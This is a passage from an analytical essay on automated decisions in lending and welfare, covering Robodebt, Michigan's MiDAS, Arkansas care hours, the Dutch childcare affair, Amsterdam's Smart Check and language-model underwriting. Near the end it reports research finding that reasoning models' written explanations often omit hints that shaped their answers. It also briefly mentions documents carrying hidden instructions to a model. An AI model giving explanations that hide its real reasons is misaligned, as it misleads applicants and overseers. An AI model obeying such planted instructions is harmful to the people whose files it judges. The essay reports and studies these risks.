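If the lender predicts 6%, the actual risk is also 6%. The score is perfectly calibrated, yet the price causes half of the defaults. Now suppose a bureau's mistaken entry raises the predicted risk to 12%. The actual risk rises to 9%, so three more borrowers in every 100 default. The lender sees that people with this entry in their files default more often than others and may conclude that the entry was a useful warning.

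Refusing people credit can do similar damage by pushing them into payday loans. Lenders could measure how interest rates affect defaults by randomly assigning slightly different rates to borrowers with the same score. If borrowers with the lower rate defaulted less, the lender's higher rate would be causing some of the defaults that the score predicted.

One lender's records can't show how many good borrowers are refused everywhere. A credit bureau could help, because it already records which lenders request each person's file. If lenders also reported their decisions, the bureau could identify the people whom every lender had refused. A group of lenders could then score all of these people with a second model built on different data, such as bank transactions, and lend to a random sample of them at ordinary interest rates. If many repaid and the second model had predicted which ones would,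 borrowers would benefit from lenders using different data. If most defaulted even at ordinary rates, the lenders would mostly have been right to refuse them.

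## Government automation that harmed people, and how it was stopped

Only one agency can pay a given state benefit, so someone who relies on it is in much the same position as a borrower whom every lender refuses. The agency can also reclaim money by cutting later payments or taking a tax refund. Critics of prediction think their case is strongest for decisions about benefits, while supporters of enforceable rights expect appeals to expose a bad system before it does much damage. Failures in Australia, Michigan, Arkansas and the Netherlands test both views. Only the Dutch agency scored people with a model trained on past cases.

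### Robodebt's arithmetic

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated scheme, later nicknamed Robodebt, to find people who had received too much in benefits. Benefits depended on each fortnight's income, but the tax office had only employers' totals for longer periods, often a whole year. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared.

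Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job and spends the second half on benefits, earning nothing. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights. Suppose also, to keep the rules simple, that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Someone earning A$1,000 would then be entitled to only A$50, so the woman seems to have received A$450 too much in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits:

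13 × A$450 = A$5,850

With the 10% penalty that the department often added, the demand comes to A$6,435. She owes nothing, and both she and her employer reported her income correctly.

Casual workers could get false debts even if they were on benefits all year. A man who earns A$2,000 in one fortnight and nothing in the next is entitled to no benefit for the first and A$500 for the second. Averaging treats him as earning A$1,000 in each, which entitles him to only A$50 a fortnight, or A$100 in total, so he is told he owes A$400 for every four weeks. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, warned about averaging in 2017, although he then thought that "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

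The department had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement. Staff had also examined the file and could ask employers for details. Robodebt replaced most of this work with a letter telling people to go online and explain the difference. If they didn't reply, or the department didn't accept their explanation, the software averaged their income and raised the debt. Some people had to find evidence of what they had earned five years earlier, which nobody had told them to keep. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* gives these details from the report of the royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence.

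A pilot had suggested that 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. The department went ahead, and wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. Some people died by suicide after the department told them they owed money.

### Four years of successful appeals

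Australians could challenge a Robodebt before an independent tribunal, and many who did won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected averaging, yet the scheme continued. The decisions came from the tribunal's first tier, which generally didn't publish its social security rulings. Each decision cancelled only the debt in question, so the department could keep using the same calculation for other people's debts.

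The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that the government publish important first-tier decisions and make sure senior officials see them. Either step would have made it harder for the department to treat each defeat as an isolated case.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, had a good chance to stop Robodebt in 2017. But an official at the Department of Social Services concealed legal advice that the scheme was unlawful, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. The scheme continued for more than two more years.

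Legal action finally ended Australia's Robodebt scheme. In November 2019 the government conceded, in a case Deanna Amato brought with help from Victoria Legal Aid, that her debt had no lawful basis. The law firm Gordon Legal began a class action the same month, and the government stopped raising debts based only on averaged income. It later promised to cancel the debts and refund the money.

The class action first settled for A$112 million, including legal costs, on top of the refunds. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people it covered got nothing, mostly because the department had calculated their debts from payslips, bank statements and other evidence of their actual earnings. The judge thought their claims would probably fail, even if a Robodebt letter had prompted the calculation. He also saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and said a mistake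 is usually a more likely explanation than a conspiracy.

The royal commission then uncovered new evidence. The claimants appealed against the first settlement and added a claim for misfeasance in public office, which covers officials who knowingly or recklessly exceed their powers. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, approved a second settlement of A$475 million, which also covers relatives who developed a psychiatric illness because of a victim's death. The second sum is more than four times the first, which suggests that the inquiry's evidence helped the claimants considerably. Challengers with evidence also did far better in the 168 cases that Stewart collected, though few of them had a royal commission's help in finding it.

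About 125,000 people registered for a payment, and the scheme cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). If everyone who registered qualifies, they will receive an average of about A$3,500 after the company that funded the case takes A$35 million. Services Australia expects fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who want an individual assessment will have to wait until at least mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

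Officials have faced fewer consequences. An official inquiry found that 12 public servants had breached their code of conduct 97 times, according to SBS News' *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* found that two of the six people the royal commission had referred had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for cabinet, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. Neither will face prosecution, because their key admissions couldn't be used as evidence in a criminal court.

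### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency made similar mistakes and imposed harsher penalties. In October 2013 it began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which compared claimants' information with what employers had reported. When the two conflicted, the software sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire and allowed ten days for a reply. If she didn't answer, or the software rejected her answer, it could find her guilty of fraud without an employee looking at the case. In a later federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, claimants alleged that MiDAS also spread a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks of that quarter, much as Robodebt averaged a year's income.

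Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. The agency could reclaim the benefits, add a penalty of up to four times that amount and charge interest, so an alleged overpayment of $1,000 could become a debt of $5,000 before interest. The agency could collect the debt from wages and tax refunds.

A mismatch between two records may show that someone was overpaid, but fraud also requires intent. A claimant might have misread the form, or her employer might have made the mistake. The agency eventually reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from about two years. Robert Charette reported in IEEE Spectrum in 2018 that 85% of the 40,195 findings made by software alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which an employee had some part. In total, about 44,000 findings, or 70%, were wrong.

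Employees may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap between 85% and 44% doesn't show that they halved the error rate. Human involvement was still a poor safeguard, since more than two in five of the findings that involved employees were wrong.

Claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings later that year. It refunded about $21 million. A separate lawsuit, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, sought damages for harm that a refund couldn't repair, such as bankruptcy. The state argued that the claimants had sued too late and couldn't recover damages. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the first argument in 2019 and the second in 2022, and the state then settled for $20 million. A judge approved the settlement in January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS started.

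### Home care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas pays carers to help disabled people at home so that they don't have to move into a nursing home. Until 2016, nurses visited each person and used their own judgement to set the hours of care. The state then began using a formula called RUGs. A nurse entered answers to a long questionnaire, and the software put the person in one of about two dozen groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, and that the nurse couldn't explain why.

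*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of the people in the programme had their hours cut sharply. The state called the formula "much more objective" than nurses, who might have favourites. It may well have been, but applying a formula consistently couldn't make up for missing information or faulty code.

Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and the case forced the state to reveal how the formula worked. Lecher reports that the software company had installed a version that left out problems related to diabetes. The company had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. A person appealing alone could have shown that she needed more help, but would have had little chance of finding a coding error that affected hundreds of others.

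The plaintiffs won with arguments that would have worked even if the code had contained no errors. A federal court ruled that Arkansas had violated due process, and a state court struck down the formula in 2018 because officials had introduced it without properly notifying the public. The state adopted a different system in 2019, and in 2023 it settled further litigation by paying damages and promising to explain future cuts in detail.

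### From caseworkers to designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, had described the change that Arkansas made. They studied how the Dutch state handled student grants and traffic fines. At first, officials decided these cases themselves and had some freedom to interpret the rules. Then computers guided officials through each case on a screen, and later handled most cases without them. Bovens and Zouridis call the result a system-level bureaucracy, in which the people who turn the law into software have the most discretion.

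If the designer of an automated system misreads a rule, the mistake affects everyone the system assesses. A caseworker's mistake affects only her own clients, since her colleagues may read the rule correctly. The designer may also never meet a claimant, which removes the temptation to play favourites but also the chance to notice that something is wrong.

Robodebt's designers made such a choice when they decided to average income automatically. The proposal sent to a cabinet committee in 2015 didn't mention averaging, and stated that officials would assess income as before. Staff who saw the results had little power to correct them. A whistleblower said in 2017 that officers were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence the department already had.

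Bovens and Zouridis therefore argue that oversight has to cover the people who design the systems. The Australian commission similarly recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government services, under which agencies would release their rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. That framework was still at the proposal stage in 2026. The commission also recommended a body with the power to audit automated decisions.

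### The Dutch childcare affair

The Netherlands pays parents a childcare benefit in advance. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model to choose which claims officials should check by hand. Unlike Robodebt, the model learned from past claims that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and scored new claims on how likely they were to be incorrect. An incorrect claim could be an honest mistake, so a high score was not evidence of fraud. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials who checked high-scoring claims received no explanation of the score.

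For more than two years, the model also used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data. Entitlement could depend on legal residence, but the tax authority could have checked that without treating foreign nationality as a sign of risk.

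The model only selected whom to check; the ruinous debts came from how the tax authority then applied the law. Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the benefit covers €10,000, but the parents can document only €11,500 of the costs. Under a proportional rule, the family would keep about €9,583 and repay €417. The tax authority instead reclaimed the full €10,000, and the country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Parents had to prove they were entitled to the money, often without being told which document was missing.

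Officials had also suspended payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected a childcare agency of fraud. The best-known case began in 2014, when about 300 families lost their benefits in an investigation of one agency. That decision can't be attributed to the risk model. In 2017 a lawyer inside the tax authority advised in a memo that it had treated these parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors didn't follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

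Parents, their lawyers, two members of parliament and journalists kept drawing attention to the affair until a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020. The government resigned the following month. Parents who qualify as victims receive at least €30,000, but the state has taken years to work out what else many of them lost.

If the tax authority had chosen which parents to check by lottery instead of using the model, foreign nationals would not have faced extra checks because of their nationality. But any parent who failed a check could still have lost a year's benefit over a small gap in the paperwork.

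### What better software could have fixed

The causes differed between the four cases, so the same remedy would not have worked in all of them.

| | Software | Law or policy | Officials' conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Calculated the averages as intended | Averaging had no legal basis, and people had to disprove the debt | Misled the Ombudsman |
| MiDAS | Treated mismatches and unanswered questions as fraud | Penalties of up to four times the overpayment | Fought the damages claim for seven years |
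| Arkansas | Left out diabetes problems and miscoded cerebral palsy | Fixed hours replaced nurses' judgement | Resisted an audit of the formula |
| Dutch childcare | Scored foreign nationals as riskier | A small gap in the evidence could cost a year's benefit | Ignored internal legal advice |

Only Arkansas had programming mistakes in the ordinary sense. An engineer who compared Robodebt's code with its specification might have found nothing wrong, because the averaging was in the specification. Citron's proposal to test software on cases with known answers would have caught the problem only if someone had worked out the answers from the law. A lawyer could have written a good test case in ten minutes, based on the woman who earned A$26,000 before she lost her job.

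These cases give only limited support to a ban on prediction. A ban would have removed the Dutch model, but the other three systems would have been outside its main target. In all but the Arkansas system, people were presumed to owe money or to have cheated until they proved otherwise. People in Arkansas weren't accused of anything, but they still had to challenge a formula they couldn't see.

### How institutions respond to a challenge

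Pi and colleagues studied 43 disputes over algorithms, drawn from an incident database, earlier research and the news, and found six common responses. The disputes range from welfare cuts to chatbots and data centres, and include the Arkansas and Dutch cases. Robodebt is not among them, so it can serve as an independent check on the six responses.

| Response | Example from the 43 cases | Robodebt |
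|---|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada called its chatbot "a separate legal entity" | Officials said averaging applied only to people who had failed to supply information |
| Deny or minimise harm | Arkansas pointed to people whose hours had risen | A minister answered a whistleblower without addressing the false debts |
| Restrict challenges | Arkansas said people had to finish internal appeals before suing | The department didn't appeal against its tribunal defeats, so no higher body ruled on averaging |
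| Defend the system | Britain's prime minister called an exam-grading algorithm "robust" | Officials told the Ombudsman that averaging used the best available evidence |
| Withhold information | Idaho called its formula for care budgets a trade secret | Officials withheld legal advice |
| Concede slowly or in part | Arkansas paid individuals but resisted an audit | The department added a manual check and continued the scheme |

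Some of these responses can be legitimate. An agency may honestly believe its system works, and internal appeals are often quicker than lawsuits. But each response burdens the challenger far more than the institution. A disabled woman who has lost half her care can't easily wait several years for a judge to reject an argument about procedure.

The team also identified five things that affected whether challenges succeeded. It helped if people could trace a concrete harm to a particular organisation, if they formed a visible coalition, if they framed the dispute in a way that gave them a route to winning, and if the institution had a cheap alternative. Challengers also needed someone with the power to enforce a result. Strength in one respect couldn't always make up for weakness in another.

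After Britain cancelled exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, an algorithm lowered nearly 40% of the A-level grades that teachers had recommended. The government backed down within days. Students could see exactly what they had lost, everyone knew who was responsible, and the teachers' grades were ready to use.

People with disabilities in Idaho sued in 2012 after a formula cut their care budgets. The state refused to reveal how the formula worked, and the plaintiffs' lawyers argued that nobody could have a fair chance to challenge a secret calculation. In 2017 the state agreed to replace the formula. In 2025 a court held the responsible department in contempt for its delays and appointed someone to supervise the work, which was still unfinished in 2026.

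The Idaho and Arkansas cases both suggest that challengers can succeed by arguing about procedure. They may need only the letter an agency sent them to prove that it gave no reasons, whereas proving that a formula is inaccurate takes data that the agency controls. But the agency can then fix its letters and keep a bad formula.

Pi and colleagues inferred the five factors from the same cases they explain, and they chose disputes that had attracted public attention. Having five factors also makes it fairly easy to explain any outcome afterwards. Robodebt, for example, lasted more than four years even though it had identifiable victims, one responsible government and an older manual process to return to. The best explanation within this framework is that stopping it would have required the government to give up savings it had promised and officials to admit they had broken the law, but this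 would have been harder to predict in 2015.

Of the 15 disputes over bias or the allocation of things like benefits, care and grades, eight are recorded as ending with the institution abandoning its system. Public challenges can therefore work, but we can't tell from these disputes how often they do. A study like this leaves out people who never made a public challenge, such as a claimant who repaid a false debt because she had thrown away her payslips.

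Before collecting any money, an agency could measure how often people who owe nothing would fail to clear themselves. Caseworkers could get employers' records for a random sample of the people its software flagged and establish who owed money. The agency could then send everyone in the sample the proposed letter, with collection suspended, and count how many of those without a debt failed to show it. To find out whether a learned model helped, it could check a second group, chosen by lottery, in the same way. If most innocent people could correct the software's mistakes, appeals would be a reasonable safeguard, but if many couldn't, the agency would have to prove each debt before asking anyone to pay.

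## What carries over from credit to public decisions

Formulas have a long record in lending and, on the whole, a good one. It counts in favour of scoring citizens only if public agencies work under conditions like those that helped lenders. Five of these conditions seem to matter most:

- The organisation soon learns how its decisions turned out.
- It loses money when it gets them wrong.
- A person it refuses can go elsewhere.
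- People broadly agree on a single aim.
- The law provides notice, reasons and a way to correct mistakes.

The first two give an organisation the information and the motive to improve its formula. The third limits the damage when the formula is wrong. The fourth is needed to define what counts as a mistake, and the fifth helps with mistakes that only the person affected can see.

Credit meets these conditions only in part. A lender sees whether the people it approved repay, but not whether the people it refused would have. It loses far more when a borrower defaults than when it refuses someone who would have repaid. A refused borrower can apply to other lenders, but they may buy the same faulty credit file. The agreed aim is repayment, which leaves out whether the loan would benefit the borrower. The dispute process is weakest when a bureau has confused one person with another.

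### Benefits, bail, grades and visas

The table applies the conditions to four kinds of public decision.

| Decision | Outcome soon known | Decider loses by erring | Person can go elsewhere | Single agreed aim | Notice, reasons, correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit | For approved loans | Mainly on defaults | Usually | Mostly | Yes, with gaps |
| Benefits | For claims that staff check | Often gains by refusing | No | No | Appeals, often slow |
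| Bail | For people released | Only after a bad release | No | In some places | A short hearing |
| British exam grades, 2020 | Never | Only politically | No | No | Very little |
| Canadian visitor visas | Hardly ever for people refused | Very little | No | No | Brief reasons, no ordinary appeal |

The biggest difference between benefits and credit is who pays for a mistake. Suppose an agency wrongly stops a $6,000 benefit for 100 people, and 20 of them appeal and win. The agency pays those 20 what it already owed them and spends $500 on each appeal, or $10,000 in all. It keeps $480,000 from the other 80, so the mistake leaves it $470,000 better off. To remove that gain, it would have to pay each winner another $23,500 in compensation. Officials may care a great deal about claimants, but their agency still saves money through an error that would cost a lender money.

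Bail decisions meet the first condition better, because a released defendant either appears in court or doesn't, usually within months. Some laws also limit judges to a narrow aim. But a jailed defendant can't look for another court, and judges hear far more about bad releases than about needless detention.

The algorithm that replaced British exams in 2020 was a poor way to grade individual pupils. Teachers ranked their pupils, and the software turned most of the rankings into grades using a pattern based largely on each school's past results. An outstanding pupil could therefore be denied a top grade because her school had rarely produced one. The government wanted national results to resemble those of earlier years, while each pupil wanted a grade for her own work. Nobody could check whether a pupil's grade was right, because she never sat the exam.

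Visas have a version of the selective labels problem. An applicant who is refused can't show that she would have gone home on time. Canada uses software to sort visitor-visa applications by risk, and publishes an impact assessment that assigns a level from I to IV based on weighted answers to a questionnaire. Das and colleagues compared the assessment with Reddit discussions in which applicants tried to work out the criteria from one another's results. People who post on Reddit may be unusually worried or unlucky, so the study can't show how most applicants fare. But these applicants evidently hadn't got what they needed from the assessment. Das and colleagues also argue that it doesn't adequately capture the harm of waiting. A student whose visa arrives after term has started may have lost her place, even though the decision was correct.

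### Amsterdam's Smart Check

An agency can try to make up for missing conditions with careful design. Amsterdam tried this in 2019, when it began designing Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators could demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations of applicants found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. It also expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the text of a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. When a reporter requested the code and documents, the city handed over everything at once, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical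 AI*.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. It left out nationality, gender, age and postcodes. Its designers chose a type of model that people can inspect fairly easily. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an enforcement officer, who checked whether it deserved investigation. A second employee would then investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit, according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*.

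The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's privacy advisers approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. Its members persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age, but in March 2022 they called for the experiment to end. They wrote that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

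In its first tests, the model wrongly flagged men more often than women, and applicants with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones. The table gives Lighthouse Reports' figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under this original model.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
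| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the last measure. The city chose the measure in the second row, wrong flags as a share of all applicants, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This was reasonable, but it can leave people who did nothing to deserve a flag more likely to get one in one group than in the other. The figures imply that the city classed about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones as worth investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged exactly 14% of each group, it would still have flagged 35% of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing to deserve it, compared with 26% of the Dutch. The classification was also doubtful, since the city admitted that its staff had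 labelled cases partly by subjective judgement.

To narrow the gap, the team gave more weight in training to past errors by people with Western nationalities and less to those by people with non-Western nationalities. It did the reverse for applications that hadn't needed investigation. Most of the gap disappeared, but the gap for full-time parents grew, and so did the difference in how often a flag was wrong. In internal tests, the model seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers, who tended to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

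The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in 2023. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias also returned, but in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch applicants.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the cutoff was too low. Over half of the training cases were worth investigating, but caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people, so a score of 0.56 meant something different in the pilot. The city could have fixed this by raising the cutoff. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and the sample was small. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women. A gap that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time if the model treated both groups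 alike. A longer pilot might have settled the question, but it would have exposed more people to a model that might be discriminating against them.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

People involved still disagree about what went wrong. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, thinks no adjustment could have saved it, because the city was judging people on behaviour it could not predict. He would prefer an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that stopping the pilot meant going back to caseworkers, who have their own biases. Anke van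 der Vliet of the Participation Council doesn't dispute that, and says the council had always considered the old process discriminatory.

The pilot is weak evidence for de Zwart's broadest claim, since a badly set cutoff explains part of the failure, but it is good evidence that checks on old data aren't enough. The Dutch researcher Hilde Weerts says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that you can only really establish discrimination once it has happened. That is a strong reason to start with a small pilot and be willing to stop it. But Berkers is right that the city should have held its caseworkers to the same test. The city promised a report on their biases and then postponed it several times.

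Better statistics also couldn't settle whether the city should have been doing this at all. The city had worked on the project for years before the council member Elisabeth IJmker learned of it, in the month the pilot was due to begin. By then the city had chosen a definition of fairness, a choice she thought was political.

### Australia's unfinished framework

Australia's royal commission on Robodebt recommended a legal framework for automated decisions in July 2023. The government consulted on one from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024). In July 2026, the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* listed the framework as a priority for the Attorney-General to develop. Henry Fraser, of Queensland University of Technology's law school, notes that the listing renews a commitment the commission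 had called for three years earlier.

From 10 December 2026, a narrower duty will require organisations covered by the privacy law to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their software makes and what kinds of personal information it uses to make them (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). A claimant who reads the policy will learn that an agency uses software, but not why the agency refused her claim.

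Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 that would go much further. It would generally forbid agencies from automating discretionary judgements, and would require risk assessments, notice, explanations, a public register, and a human able to override high-risk decisions. The Ombudsman could audit the systems. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) lists only the bill's introduction and second reading, both on that day. The bill may well not progress, since parliament has removed four of the five other bills listed under her name from its agenda.

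Chaney's best example is aged care. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that for most of a year, an automated tool determined older people's support packages, and staff could not change a result they thought was wrong. After complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate, the government allowed corrections, but only of results that are "clearly incorrect". A mandatory power to override would have helped if staff also had the time and the facts to use it well.

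Parliament has already passed changes to the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disabled people's support, and they became law on 20 August 2026, according to abilityNEWS. Under the changes, computers may carry out some administrative tasks, such as processing claims and payments, and the agency must publish details of certain arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). Chaney says the government is also introducing automated tools to determine who is eligible and how much support they get.

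Those are very different tasks. If software pays an invoice twice, the accounts will show it within weeks, and everyone will agree it was a mistake. If software gives someone too few hours of care, that person may go to hospital or rely on a relative, and the agency may record only a saving. People who need the scheme also have nowhere else to go. Seven days is long enough to read a notice about such a tool but far too short to test it. There is still time to do better on eligibility. The new access arrangements begin only in January 2028, and existing participants will be reassessed over three years, according to PWDA's *What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next* (2026).

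### Medicare, Albania and Utah

In January 2026 Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, began a six-year trial called WISeR in six states. Private companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments, including some nerve stimulators and knee operations, before Medicare pays. A licensed clinician must approve each refusal, but the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work.

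This arrangement reverses the second condition. Suppose a company would earn $1,000 from a refusal that stands and nothing from an approval. Even if it expected to lose 30% of such cases on appeal, refusing a borderline request would earn it $700 on average. Medicare could instead pay a flat fee for each review and deduct money for refusals that turn out to be wrong. It would then need to find out what happened to patients who never appealed.

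Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced in September 2025 that an AI system called Diella would become a "minister" responsible for public procurement and would free it of corruption. Reuters reported at the time that the government gave no details of human oversight. Procurement meets some of the conditions, because a state loses money by overpaying and a losing bidder can look for other customers. But software that scores bids can't prevent an official from writing the specification to suit a friend's company, which may then win an honest comparison of the bids. Giving the software a ministerial title also makes it less clear whom parliament should question when a contract goes wrong.

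Utah chose an easier task, prescribing for acne. Since October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has been able to issue new prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). Patient and doctor want the same thing, they can see within weeks or months whether the skin has improved, and a dissatisfied patient can visit another doctor. Acne prescribing is therefore closer to lending than welfare is on the first, third and fourth conditions.

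Loosening supervision in stages is sensible, but 100 patients are too few to reveal rare mistakes. If the software made a serious error in 1% of cases, there would be a 37% chance that the first 100 patients included none. For the first 500 patients, that chance would be below 1%. The decision to relax the checks should therefore depend more on what the doctors find than on the number of patients. A good record on acne creams would also be little reason to trust the software with stronger drugs.

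### When a language model replaces the scorecard

Unlike a scorecard, a language model has no table of points that anyone could print. It takes the application as text and generates an answer, which may change if someone rewords the application or submits the same text again. The company that supplies the model may also replace it, so earlier test results may not apply to the system now in use.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Donald Bowen and three co-authors tested several commercial language models on real mortgage applications, changing only the applicant's stated race and credit score. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often and charging them higher interest rates. Black applicants needed a credit score about 120 points higher than white applicants to have the same chance of approval. Telling the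 models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals and narrowed the gap in rates.

One sentence in the instructions changed who would get a loan, which is encouraging but also rather alarming. The same remedy may not work elsewhere. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks gave models job applications along with realistic details about the employer. Instructions against bias no longer worked reliably, and the models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. Newer models may do better on both tests, but an agency still can't assume that a bias will run in the same direction, or respond to the same remedy, from one task to the next.

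A language model can also write a fluent explanation that leaves out what changed its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The questions were not about credit, but American lenders must give the actual reasons for their decisions, and a model's written explanation is poor evidence of those reasons.

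A lender could test the model's explanation by changing details of the application and running it again. Suppose the model approves the woman's application in 30 of 100 runs, and its stated reason for the refusals is her short credit history. With a longer history, it approves her in 32 runs. Without the late payment, it approves her in 80, so the late payment was the main reason and the explanation was wrong. Using the majority decision from repeated runs would also make the model more consistent, but it would not correct a bias that affects every run.

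But a language model, unlike a scorecard, can read the whole file, including the woman's letter about her stay in hospital, compare the dates with the missed payments, and request a missing document from her. A lender could do this for everyone it refuses, not just the few an underwriter has time to phone.

The lender could use the language model only to record whether the letter documents a hospital stay, and use the scorecard to determine how many points that adds. This would separate the two tasks in the study that Dawes cited, where doctors were good at spotting features in a biopsy but poor at combining them into a prognosis. If a stay added 20 points, the woman would clear the cutoff. She could see the recorded fact and the points, and dispute either. The lender would still need safeguards against forged letters and against documents with hidden instructions to the model.

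Public agencies will often have to buy these systems, and sellers don't always tell them much. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 fact sheets that companies filled in for American state and local governments. The form asks 23 open questions about matters such as data and testing, but the answers often lacked the detail an agency would need to judge the product. Some companies treated the form as advertising. The study suggests using the form to start a conversation and following up with independent tests.

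A good test for a benefits agency would use old appeals whose correct outcomes independent lawyers had established. The agency could give the same files to caseworkers, to a language model that decided alone, and to a model that only extracted facts for use in a published rule. Some files should contain planted errors, and others should repeat another file's account in worse English. If a model found more of the errors than the caseworkers did and treated badly written letters like polished ones, the agency would have a reason to try it on live appeals, at first only where its decision would restore a payment.
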